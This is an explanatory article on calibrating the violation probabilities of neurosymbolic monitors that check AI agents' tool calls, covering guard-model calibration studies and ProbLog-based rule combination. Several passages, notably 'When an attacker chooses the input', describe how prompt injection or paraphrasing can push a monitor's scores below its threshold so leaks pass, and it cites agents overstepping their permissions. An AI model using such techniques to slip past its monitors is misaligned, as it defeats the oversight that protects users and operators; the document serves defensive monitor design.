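# Calibrated uncertainty in neurosymbolic monitors of AI agents

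## What does a calibrated probability that an agent is breaking a rule mean?

A neurosymbolic monitor is a program that checks an AI agent's proposed actions against a written policy. Its neural part estimates facts about each action, and its symbolic part applies explicit rules to those estimates to calculate how likely the action is to break the policy (the violation probability). Whether to act on a violation probability of, say, 0.9 depends on how often actions given that number turn out to be violations.

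### Agents, tool calls and monitors

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read and write files, send messages and use web services. It works through a task in steps, and each step that touches the outside world is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as "send email" with an address and an attachment. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps an employee email contracts to an outside vendor and accidentally includes confidential data. A reasoning error can cause such a leak, and an attacker can cause one deliberately by planting instructions in text that the agent will read (prompt injection).

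A monitor sits between the agent and its tools. Computer security has long used a strict version called a reference monitor. *VIGIL* (2026) defines this as a trusted component that nothing can bypass and that aborts any security-relevant event that violates a policy. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe a cycle in which the agent proposes a tool call and the monitor suspends it, projects the state it would produce, and checks that state against the policy. If the state complies, the tool runs and the monitor records the change. Otherwise the monitor blocks the call, and the agent gets an explanation and can try something else.

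*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that looks up an order, checks the return policy and then tries to issue a refund. The policy requires that the returned item has arrived, but the monitor's record shows that the customer has not shipped it. The monitor blocks the refund, and the agent asks for confirmation of the return. Some monitors have an option between allowing and blocking a call. *RATION* (2026) blocks calls that break an explicit rule, but holds calls that exceed a behavioural threshold and prompts the agent to reconsider them.

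Similar monitors are already in wide use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that examines a coding agent's riskier tool calls before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

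That classifier, however, gives only a yes or a no, and its error rates alone don't determine the probability that a blocked call is dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. At those rates, if one call in a thousand is dangerous, only about one blocked call in six would be dangerous, because harmless calls are so much more common. If one call in a hundred is dangerous, about two in three blocked calls would be. A violation probability is supposed to give someone reviewing a blocked call the figure that applies to it.

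### One email in three stages

Under a small example policy, an action is a violation if the recipient is external and the file is confidential, or if the recipient is external and the file contains credentials (passwords or access keys). An agent proposes to email a file.

The policy refers to three predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the action or its context: the recipient is external, the file is confidential, and the file contains credentials. The grounding step determines whether each predicate is true in this case, or how probable it is. A list of company addresses may settle whether the recipient is external. Confidentiality is harder to determine because a spreadsheet of customer names often carries no label, so the monitor relies on a neural model's estimate. Barke and Murali write that language models have made predicates "cheap to evaluate but difficult to trust".

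Next, the rules combine the three estimates into one violation probability. Adding the probabilities of the two ways of breaking the policy would be wrong, because a file can be confidential and also contain credentials. Finally, the monitor compares the violation probability with a threshold and allows or blocks the email.

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these stages when checking chatbot replies. A language model assigns probabilities to the predicates, and a probabilistic logic program applies the rules. If any safety rule's probability exceeds 0.5, the system refuses or rewrites the reply.

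A monitor can miss a likely violation if it applies a threshold to each fact instead of to the final probability. In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, an outgoing call depends on two earlier messages, and a classifier estimates the probabilities that they contain protected information at 0.45 and 0.25. A monitor that rounds each fact to yes or no at 0.5 treats both messages as safe and allows the call. Yet if the two facts are independent, the probability that at least one message contains protected information is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59.

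### Calibration and how to measure it

A monitor is calibrated if, among the actions to which it gives probability p, a fraction p are violations. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) quotes the UK Met Office's explanation that, over a long run of days with an 80% forecast of rain, it should rain on about 80% of them, so one dry day doesn't make the forecast wrong. If f(X) is the monitor's probability and Y = 1 means a violation, the condition is P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p for every p.

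Suppose a monitor gives each of 100 actions a 0.9 probability of being a violation, and a later review finds that 60 of them were violations. The monitor is overconfident, because its stated probability is 0.3 higher than the observed rate of 0.6. This overconfidence can only be detected by reviewing multiple actions.

Once the agent has written the email, the recipient either is external or is not, so the 0.9 expresses the monitor's uncertainty given its evidence. Other systems attach a probability to something that has not happened yet. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a half-written reply will end up unsafe by letting the language model finish the reply 16 times and counting the share of endings that a judge model rates unsafe. The system is calibrated to the extent that it predicts this share, so its calibration is relative to the judge model's labels.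 Any calibration figure similarly depends on who decided what counted as a violation.

The usual summary measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts cases into bins of similar score, takes the gap between average score and observed rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{average score in bin } b - \text{share of violations in bin } b\,\right|$$

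If the example also included 300 actions scored 0.1, 30 of them violations, their gap would be zero and the ECE over all 400 actions would be 100/400 × 0.3 = 0.075. That looks good, even though every high score was off by 0.3. Most of an agent's actions are harmless, so a low ECE can easily hide poorly calibrated scores in the few cases where the monitor might need to block an action.

ECE also has two versions, and their results can differ widely. The formula above compares the predicted probability of the event with its frequency, as *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) does in an audit of models that read chest X-rays. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the model's confidence in whichever answer it chose with how often that answer was right. Suppose a monitor assigns a violation probability of 0.1 to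 100 actions, of which 20 are violations, and 0.9 to another 100, which are all violations. It understates the risk by 0.1 in both groups, so the event version gives an error of 0.1. The confidence version treats a 0.1 probability of "violation" as 0.9 confidence in "safe", so it pools all 200 cases at 0.9. Since 180 of the 200 answers are correct, it gives an error of zero. The event version is the better choice for blocking decisions.

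Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a binned calibration measure can jump when a tiny change in one score pushes a case into the next bin.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. For the 100 actions given a probability of 0.9, it is (60 × 0.1² + 40 × 0.9²)/100 = 0.33. If the monitor had given each action 0.6, it would have been 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.6, and Silva Filho and colleagues call this part calibration loss. The remaining 0.24 is refinement loss, which comes from giving violations and harmless actions the same probability. Only better evidence about the individual actions can reduce it, because rescaling would still give them all the same probability.

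Calibration alone therefore doesn't make a monitor useful. If 2% of an agent's actions are violations, a monitor that reports 0.02 every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish violations from other actions. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about medical forecasts. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) argues that good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a probability to be useful, and recommends reporting measures like the Brier score instead. This is a fair warning against relying on ECE alone. But the Brier score combines calibration loss with the loss from failing to separate violations from other actions, and a reader who sees "0.9" on a blocked email particularly wants to know the calibration loss. It makes sense to report both ECE and the Brier score.

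### Good ranking is not calibration

Many evaluations of monitors measure detection rather than either of these. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the monitor flags. F1 is their harmonic mean at one chosen threshold, and AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises them over all thresholds.

AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.3 becomes 0.09, preserves the order and therefore the AUPRC, but a calibrated monitor would no longer be calibrated. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves the same invariance for AUROC, a related ranking measure, and notes that the Brier score is not invariant. F1 is no better as evidence of calibration, because it depends only on which side of the threshold each action falls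 on.

Real systems can classify well and still be poorly calibrated. Liu and colleagues found that one guard model, a classifier trained to label text safe or unsafe, had an F1 of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9% on the same set of adversarial prompts. *NEXUS* (2026) scores the plans of tool-using agents, and passing its raw scores through a fitted S-shaped curve cut ECE about 6.5-fold. The curve always rises, so it keeps the scores in the same order, and a ranking measure would have shown no improvement.

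In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a neurosymbolic monitor that warns when an agent's run is heading for failure. They evaluated its scores by AUPRC and used past successful runs to set the alarm threshold so that about 10% of such runs would raise a false alarm. This is a sensible way to use a score that ranks runs well, but it doesn't give an operator the probability that a given run will fail.

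### Three kinds of number, and what a threshold needs

A monitor's "0.1" can mean different things. If the monitor is calibrated, one in ten actions with that score is a violation. If the number is a sound upper bound, the true probability is at most 0.1, provided that the stated assumptions hold, and may be far lower. If the number is a score that only ranks actions, we can infer that the action is more suspicious than one scored 0.05, but nothing else.

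The difference becomes practical when someone has to choose the blocking threshold. Say that blocking a harmless email costs 1 unit of lost work, and letting a violation through costs 9. If the probability of a violation is p, blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1 and allowing has an expected cost of p × 9. Blocking is cheaper whenever p is above 0.1. The general rule, which *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits to the computer scientist Charles Elkan, is

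threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

A threshold of 0.5 is right only when a missed violation and a false alarm are equally bad. PL-Guard uses 0.5 in its experiments, but Chatterji and colleagues write that unsafe replies are the more serious failure. On that view, a lower threshold would make more sense if the probabilities were calibrated.

With a calibrated monitor, the rule applies directly. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that a decision-maker who sees only a calibrated score minimizes expected loss by treating it as the true probability. For 100 emails scored 0.3, the expected loss is 70 units if the monitor blocks them all and 270 if it allows them all, so it blocks them.

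A monitor that squares the scores ranks the same emails equally well, but it reports 0.09 instead of 0.3. Because 0.09 is below the threshold, the monitor lets all 100 emails through, which adds 200 units of loss.

A sound upper bound errs in the other direction, toward blocking too much. If the bound is at or below 0.1, so is the true probability, and allowing the email is the right choice. If the true probability is 0.05 and the bound is 0.15, the monitor blocks an email it should have allowed. Loose bounds therefore block useful work, but the looseness never causes the monitor to allow a violation.

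Developers can still find a workable threshold for a ranking score by testing it on labelled cases. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) does this with a statistical procedure that picks the threshold for an imperfect safety signal. Silva Filho and colleagues note that the search for the best threshold has to be repeated whenever the share of violations changes or the relative seriousness of missed violations and false alarms changes. With calibrated probabilities, developers can adjust for a change in the seriousness of these errors by moving the threshold, and for a known change in the share of violations by applying a standard correction.

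Flores and colleagues observe that a fixed threshold requires very little calibration, only that cases scored above the threshold have a true risk above it and cases scored below have a true risk below it. A monitor with a single threshold of 0.1 could score a risk of 0.6 as 0.9, or the reverse, without making a worse decision. But leaking a production password does more harm than leaking a lunch menu, and when the harm differs between actions, so do the thresholds. The probabilities then have to be accurate over the whole range of thresholds in use.

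### Tractable and auditable

A monitor needs a calibrated probability before the agent's action takes effect, such as before an email is sent. The calculation is tractable if the monitor can compute the violation probability, or a bound on it, while the tool call waits, and if the time needed stays manageable as the policy grows. That time can grow quickly because each added true-or-false predicate doubles the number of possible combinations, from 8 with three predicates to 1,048,576 with twenty. Solko-Breslin and colleagues consider exact calculation over an agent's history often infeasible at runtime, so they compute an upper bound instead.

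A verdict is auditable if someone who was not there can reconstruct it from the record. For the blocked email, the record must include the probability assigned to each of the three predicates, the rules in force, how the monitor combined them, and the threshold. Because PL-Guard separates its stages, an auditor can see whether a bad verdict began with a wrong fact or a badly written rule. A single classifier's "unsafe, 0.9" can't be broken down this way. However, even a complete record can contain wrong probabilities. An auditor who sees "confidential: 0.8" knows what the monitor used, but needs evidence from many other files to know whether 0.8 was well calibrated.

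## Can the neural model's probabilities for individual facts be trusted?

In the email example, the monitor starts with probabilities of 0.5 that the recipient is external, 0.8 that the file is confidential and 0.6 that it contains credentials. The rules can only combine these inputs, so their result is no more reliable than the inputs. The meaning of a number like 0.8 depends on how the monitor obtained it.

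### Reading a probability from a language model

The cheapest method uses the model's next-token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write. The grounding prompt in PL-Guard contains the text under review and a description of one predicate, and asks whether the predicate is true, with "True" or "False" as the only permitted answers. Chatterji and colleagues then compare the probabilities of those two tokens:

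$$\hat{p} = \frac{q^{T}}{q^{T} + q^{F}}$$

Here q^T and q^F are the model's probabilities of writing "True" and "False" next. If the model assigns 0.72 to "True", 0.18 to "False" and 0.10 to all other tokens, the predicate's probability is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8. Dividing by the sum, called renormalisation, hides how much probability went to other tokens. With 0.08 on "True", 0.02 on "False" and 0.90 on other tokens, the result is still 0.8, although the model was probably about to write something else. A careful developer therefore also logs q^T + q^F.

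The token score measures how likely the model is to write a given word. It may not match the share of such files that are confidential, and Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are uncalibrated.

Letting the model reason before it answers can make its scores less useful. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard model that outputs only a label with one that first writes out its reasoning. In the reasoning guard, 99.8% of the scores were at zero or one, probably because the written reasoning had already settled the answer. Such scores leave almost no room to adjust a threshold. When the false-positive rate was held at 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

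Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, but a developer can ask them to state a probability instead. Stated probabilities tend to be coarse. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) collected 960 of them from the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B and found only eight distinct values, two of which, 0.05 and 0.95, made up 70% of the answers.

A third option is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's output, and take the share of "True" answers. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, combine this share with a second signal, which is either a stated confidence or an average token probability:

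$$\text{conf} = \alpha \cdot \text{share of samples that agree} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{second signal}$$

The weight α is chosen separately for each model, using held-out data where available. Sampling requires repeated model calls, and its estimates are noisy. If a model answers "True" 80% of the time in the long run, the share of "True" answers in ten samples has a standard deviation of about 0.13. Sampling also measures only consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a score of 1.

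### Measuring a failure rate instead

An engineer can also ignore the model's scores and test the whole detector on N cases with known answers. If it fails k times, k/N estimates the failure rate, but a small test can easily make a detector look better than it is. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound:

$$u = F_{\beta}^{-1}(1-\alpha;\; k+1,\; N-k)$$

F_β⁻¹ is the inverse cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, and 1 − α is the confidence level (this α is unrelated to the weight above). In other words, u is the failure rate at which a test of N cases would produce k or fewer failures with probability α.

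Suppose a credentials detector misses 2 of 100 files that contain credentials, an observed miss rate of 2%. A detector with a true miss rate of 6.2% would miss 2 or fewer in 5% of such tests, so the 95% upper bound on the true miss rate is 6.2%. The bound would be 3.0% with no misses in 100 files and 2.9% with 20 misses in 1,000. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that the corresponding lower bound on a success rate holds at every sample size if the trials are independent and come from the same distribution. The bound is slightly conservative because counts are whole numbers.

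The 6.2% is an upper bound on the chance of missing credentials in a file that has them. The chance that a cleared file contains credentials also depends on how common they are. If one file in ten contains them and the detector never raises a false alarm, a cleared file has at most about a 0.7% chance of containing them. The bound is an average over the test files, so it is the same for a password in plain text as for one in a blurry screenshot.

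### What tests of guard models found

Most of the evidence on the calibration of token scores comes from guard models, which judge whole prompts or responses. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 datasets in 2024. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for responses, from MD-Judge. WildGuard classified adversarial prompts (jailbreak attacks written to get around a model's safety training) well, but with poor calibration. Several of the guards made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence.

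Some of that confidence did not depend on the text. When the prompt was a single blank space, WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5%. The original Llama Guard gave "safe" 75.5% for the same prompt, and 18.2% when the prompt was the single word "unsafe".

Newer guards can do better. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, present LLaDA-Guard, which reverses the usual procedure. It assumes that the text is unsafe, hides some of the words and measures how well the model can fill them in. Then it does the same on the assumption that the text is safe. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, and an S-shaped function turns it into a probability:

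$$s = \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe}), \qquad P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The idea is that the model has to account for the whole text, so a single alarming phrase should have less influence. LLaDA-Guard's average expected calibration error on seven held-out datasets was 8.75%, compared with 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 10.9% for WildGuard and 13.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard was the best of the tested models at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, but it made many more mistakes at over 90% confidence than LLaDA-Guard. Those are the worst mistakes for a monitor because no sensible threshold catches them.

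Even LLaDA-Guard's ECE ranged from 1.9% on one dataset to 16% on another. Its formula also assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If only 2% of an agent's emails are violations, a score of s = 0 should mean a violation probability of 0.02, not 0.5. A developer would have to adjust the formula for this.

The 14.4% and 8.75% figures come from different datasets, so the drop doesn't show that calibration improved over the two years. Results differ even for the same model on the same dataset. Liu and colleagues measured WildGuard's ECE on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, at 19.8%, while Lek and colleagues measured it at 8.0%.

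The format of a monitor's input may affect calibration more than the choice of guard. In *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), the smallest Qwen3Guard model had an ECE between 2% and 9% on ordinary prompts and responses, but 49.2% on records of agents using tools and about 40% on two benchmarks with unfamiliar written policies. AgentDoG, a guard trained on agent records, classified them much better, with an F1 of 71%, but its ECE was still 33.6%.

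Pham and colleagues rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including prompts, conversations and agent records, and trained the small Qwen3Guard on them. A calibration term in the training compares the model's confidence on each version with the average probability it assigns to the correct label on the other versions. It penalizes confidence above that average more than confidence below it. The resulting model, UniGuard, had an average ECE of 7.9% on the agent and policy benchmarks, compared with about 30% without the calibration term. However, the training cases were synthetic, and UniGuard's F1 on agent records was only 66%, so many of its verdicts are wrong even though its scores are better calibrated.

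### Temperature scaling and contextual calibration

Developers can also correct a model's scores without retraining it. Temperature scaling is the simplest way to reduce overconfidence:

1. Collect labelled examples and record the model's raw score (logit) for each answer.
2. Divide every logit by the same positive number T, and convert the results back into probabilities.
3. Choose the T that gives the correct labels the highest likelihood, and use it for all later cases.

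Setting T above 1 pulls probabilities toward 0.5. With T = 2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.99 becomes about 0.91. A probability of 0.5 stays the same, and no probability crosses 0.5. The method can therefore reduce a model's overconfidence, but it can't correct a bias toward "safe".

Temperature scaling works well when the labelled examples resemble the cases that follow. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a single temperature reduced the label-only guard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. Liu and colleagues had less success when they fitted the temperature on one small dataset and applied it to the others. On one set of test prompts, Llama Guard's ECE fell only from 28.6% to 26.0%. When they refitted the temperature on only 100 examples from the same source as the test prompts, the ECE fell to 19.9%.

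Contextual calibration targets the lean itself and needs no labels:

1. Replace the text with something that has no content, such as a space or "N/A", and record the model's probability for each answer.
2. For a real text, divide the probability of each answer by the one recorded for the empty text.
3. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the model gives "confidential" a probability of 0.2 for an empty file and 0.4 for a real one. The corrected scores are 0.4/0.2 = 2 for "confidential" and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for "not confidential", so the corrected probability of "confidential" is 2/2.75, or about 0.73. Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can change which label is more probable.

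The correction can also overshoot badly. WildGuard gives "safe" a probability of 99.5% on a blank prompt, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199. On a dataset in which every prompt is unsafe, this cut WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% to 0.2%. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, in which about 70% of the prompts are safe, the ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. An agent's ordinary actions are mostly harmless, so they resemble the second dataset more than the first.

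The table gives the average ECE before and after each correction.

| Test | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts (Liu and colleagues) | 54.0% | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Responses to jailbreak prompts (Liu and colleagues) | 20.3% | 17.1% | 24.6% |
| Agent records and unfamiliar policies (Pham and colleagues) | about 30% | 18.5% | 15.3% |

Contextual calibration reduced the error on jailbreak prompts more than temperature scaling did. But those prompts are attempts to obtain harmful content, so shifting the scores toward "unsafe" would reduce the error even if the scores became no more informative. On responses, contextual calibration increased the average error. Liu and colleagues suggest that an empty text gives a poor estimate of the model's bias when the input is a long exchange.

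### When an attacker chooses the input

Any correction fitted on past cases is reliable only if facts with a given score remain true as often as they were in those cases. Suppose a monitor gives each of 1,000 ordinary files a 0.02 probability of being confidential, and 20 of them are, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. An attacker then plants an instruction that makes the agent reword confidential files until their scores fall to 0.02 and then email them. Every file emailed this way is confidential, but the monitor still gives each one a 0.02 probability.

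Refitting the correction doesn't help much, because the score no longer contains the information needed to separate the attacker's files from the 980 harmless ones. Temperature scaling gives files with equal scores equal probabilities, so it can't raise the attacker's files above 0.02 without raising the harmless ones too.

An attacker doesn't need access to the model to do this. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection using an automatic paraphraser without access to their internals, and finds that rewording alone can exploit them. The study fixes the detectors' thresholds before exposing them to new attacks, as a real deployment would have to. It also examines how confident a detector is when it misses an attack, which a low ECE can hide.

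Adding a second model to check the first has a similar weakness. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains models to estimate whether a guard's decision is correct. On datasets not used in training, the best of these models had an ECE of 20.6%, although the models were still good at ranking correct decisions above incorrect ones.

The Clopper–Pearson bound can also fail under attack. If one file format always defeats the credentials detector, an attacker who knows this can make it miss every time, whatever miss rate the engineer measured on typical files. Solko-Breslin and colleagues state that they assume attackers can't influence tool failures. They suggest this could be justified if the detector only sees trusted inputs, or if its training has made it robust to the changes an attacker could make, but they leave others to check the assumption. It is a strong assumption for an agent that reads web pages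 and incoming email. Where a predicate allows it, a better defence is to check it without a language model, for example by looking up an email recipient's address on the company's list, because rewording the email doesn't change the result.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

A rule engine takes one probability for each predicate and derives the others using the laws of probability. If "confidential" has probability 0.8, the engine uses 0.2 for "not confidential". A language model asked about each separately may give probabilities that don't add up to 1.

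In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested whether models' probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. They used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For each label, they asked the models whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions. On average, the sum was off by 0.293 for Qwen3.8-27B's token scores, 0.122 for its stated probabilities, and 0.064 for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. In 196 of the 480 pairs, Qwen's token scores favoured "no" as the answer to both questions.

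The size of the error matters because policies contain negations and exceptions. For one label, Qwen's token scores averaged 0.11 for "the label applies" and 0.42 for "the label does not apply". Suppose a monitor's model gave the same scores when asked whether a file is confidential. A policy that uses the predicate "confidential" would get a probability of 0.11, while one that uses "not confidential" and has the rule engine negate it would get 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. If the recipient is external with probability 0.5 and the two facts are independent, the probability of sending a confidential file outside the company is about 0.06 under the first policy and 0.29 under the second. With a blocking threshold of 0.1, the monitor would block the email only under the second policy.

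A model can be well calibrated on each question and still give a fact and its negation probabilities that don't add up to 1. Suppose half of a company's files are confidential. Asked whether a file is confidential, the model answers 0.9 for half of the files and 0.1 for the rest, and 90% of the first group and 10% of the second are confidential. Asked whether a file is *not* confidential, it always answers 0.5, which is also calibrated because half of the files are not. For every file in the first group, the two answers add up to 1.4.

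Questions about several categories have the same problem. When Li and colleagues asked about the three labels one at a time, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average and Qwen's token scores to 0.71. A policy that sorts files into public, internal and confidential should therefore use one multiple-choice question, whose probabilities add up to 1 by construction. Developers can run all of these checks on unlabelled files, so the checks take much less work than measuring calibration. Passing them doesn't prove that a model is accurate, because its answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

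### From whole texts to single facts

It is unclear whether a narrow predicate is easier to calibrate than a general safety label. "The file contains credentials" has a more definite answer than "this text is unsafe". But guard models learn what "unsafe" means from large labelled datasets (40,000 examples for LLaDA-Guard), while a monitor may use a general-purpose model to judge what is "confidential" without showing it how the company uses the word.

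Li and colleagues' questions are narrower than guard labels and closer to predicates, but the answers were still unreliable. Jev gave single-label statements an average probability of 0.38, when exactly one in three was true. Abbasli and colleagues score individual factual claims instead of whole responses. For claims by GPT-4o, their method had an ECE of 0.6% on trivia questions and 41.2% on questions built around common misconceptions. They conclude that confidence alone is unreliable on adversarial inputs and that a system needs outside evidence or active cross-examination. However, they scored claims that the models had written themselves, whereas a monitor's questions are about files that somebody else wrote.

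Even when a model is asked a narrow question, other information may affect its answer. Lek and colleagues attached the same safe response to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one, and asked guard models to judge the response. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses labelled unsafe rose by 31 percentage points for WildGuard, 42 for Qwen3Guard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It hardly rose for two guards that use separate templates for prompts and responses. A monitor could make the same mistake by rating a file as more confidential because the recipient looks suspicious. Showing the model only the file when it rates confidentiality should reduce this risk.

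The guard-model results give good reason to expect overconfidence, and worse calibration on unfamiliar formats and under attack. But their ECE figures and fitted temperatures don't carry over to a predicate like "confidential", so each predicate needs its own labelled cases, drawn from the agent's real work. Correcting only the final violation probability would leave wrong facts in the audit record. For files with scores near 0.8, 100 labelled examples are enough to show that the score should have been 0.6, but not to distinguish 0.8 reliably from 0.75, because the measured share of confidential files has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

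## How do rules turn uncertain facts into one violation probability, and at what cost?

A monitor can have accurate probabilities for every fact and still report the wrong violation probability, because the rules of a policy often share facts. Both rules in the email policy depend on whether the recipient is external. ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities, defines the correct way to combine these probabilities. The calculation is easy for three facts but can become infeasible for larger policies.

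### The policy as a ProbLog program

The policy and the monitor's estimates fit into five lines of ProbLog:

```
0.5::external.
0.8::confidential.
0.6::credentials.
violation :- external, confidential.
violation :- external, credentials.
```

The first three lines are probabilistic facts. The last two are rules, in which ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and". Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013), in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas*, define the meaning of such a program through possible worlds. Each world makes every probabilistic fact either true or false, so n facts give 2ⁿ worlds. ProbLog treats the facts as independent, so the probability of the world in which exactly the facts in the set F are true is a product:

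$$P(F) = \prod_{f \in F} p_f \prod_{f \notin F} (1-p_f)$$

The rules then determine everything else in that world, including whether there is a violation. The violation probability is the total probability of the worlds in which the facts F and the rules R together imply a violation:

$$P(\text{violation}) = \sum_{F:\; F \cup R \,\models\, \text{violation}} P(F)$$

The table lists the worlds for the email. The last row combines the four worlds with an internal recipient, in which neither rule applies.

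| External | Confidential | Credentials | Probability | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16 | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06 | yes |
| yes | no | no | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04 | no |
| no | either | either | 0.50 | no |

The violation probability is 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.46.

This kind of sum is a weighted model count. A model, in this sense, is an assignment of true or false to every variable that makes a formula true. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, write the count as

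$$\mathrm{WMC}(\varphi; w) = \sum_{I \,\models\, \varphi}\; \prod_{\ell \in I} w(\ell)$$

Here φ is the formula, I is one assignment, and w gives a weight to each variable and its negation, such as 0.8 for "confidential" and 0.2 for "not confidential".

ProbLog turns the rules into a formula using the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the rules don't imply as false. The two rules become "there is a violation if and only if the recipient is external and the file is confidential, or the recipient is external and the file contains credentials". A harm the policy's author forgot to mention therefore has a violation probability of exactly zero.

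The same assumption lets a rule refer to itself. A monitor could use this to follow secret data through an agent's run:

```
tainted(X) :- secret(X).
tainted(X) :- copied(Y, X), tainted(Y).
```

A document is tainted if it is secret, or if the agent copied text into it from a tainted document. Fierens and colleagues note that ordinary first-order logic can't express such recursive definitions in general. If the agent copied text in both directions between two harmless documents, a naive translation into a formula would permit a world in which each is tainted only because the other is. They use conversion methods that remove such loops, but removing each loop typically makes the formula longer.

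ProbLog can also update on new evidence, using P(violation | evidence) = P(violation and evidence)/P(evidence). If the company's address list shows that the recipient is external, the violation probability rises to 0.46/0.5 = 0.92. The same formula gives the probability that the file is confidential if the email breaks the policy, which is 0.40/0.46, or about 0.87.

Independence applies only to the facts that carry probabilities, and a programmer can describe a dependency with additional rules. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, use rules with their own probabilities to model how bias enters a dataset. In the email policy, two such rules could replace the line `0.6::credentials`:

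```
0.7::credentials :- confidential.
0.2::credentials :- \+confidential.
```

In these rules, 70% of confidential files and 20% of other files contain credentials ("\\+" means "not"). The overall probability of credentials is still 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, but the violation probability falls from 0.46 to 0.42, because credentials are now mostly in files that already break the first rule. Kikaj, Marra and colleagues (2025) object in *DEEPGRAPHLOG for Layered Neurosymbolic AI* that somebody has to know all the dependencies and write them down, which quickly becomes impractical in complex domains. They instead let a neural network calculate a fact's probability from other facts.

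### Two rules that share a fact

Scoring each rule separately would be simpler. The first rule has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the second has 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If the rules were independent, the probability that at least one applies would be 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58. With PL-Guard's threshold of 0.5, a monitor would block the email at 0.58 but allow it at the correct value of 0.46.

The error comes from the overlap between the rules. For any two rules,

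$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

Both rules apply when all three facts are true, which has probability 0.24, but the shortcut estimates this overlap as 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. It counts the uncertainty about the recipient twice, as if the same recipient could be external for one rule and internal for the other.

Shared facts can also make the shortcut's answer too low. Suppose the second rule instead prohibited sending credentials to internal recipients. Its probability would still be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, but the two rules could never apply to the same email, so the correct total would be 0.70. The shortcut would still give 0.58, so developers can't treat its output as an upper bound.

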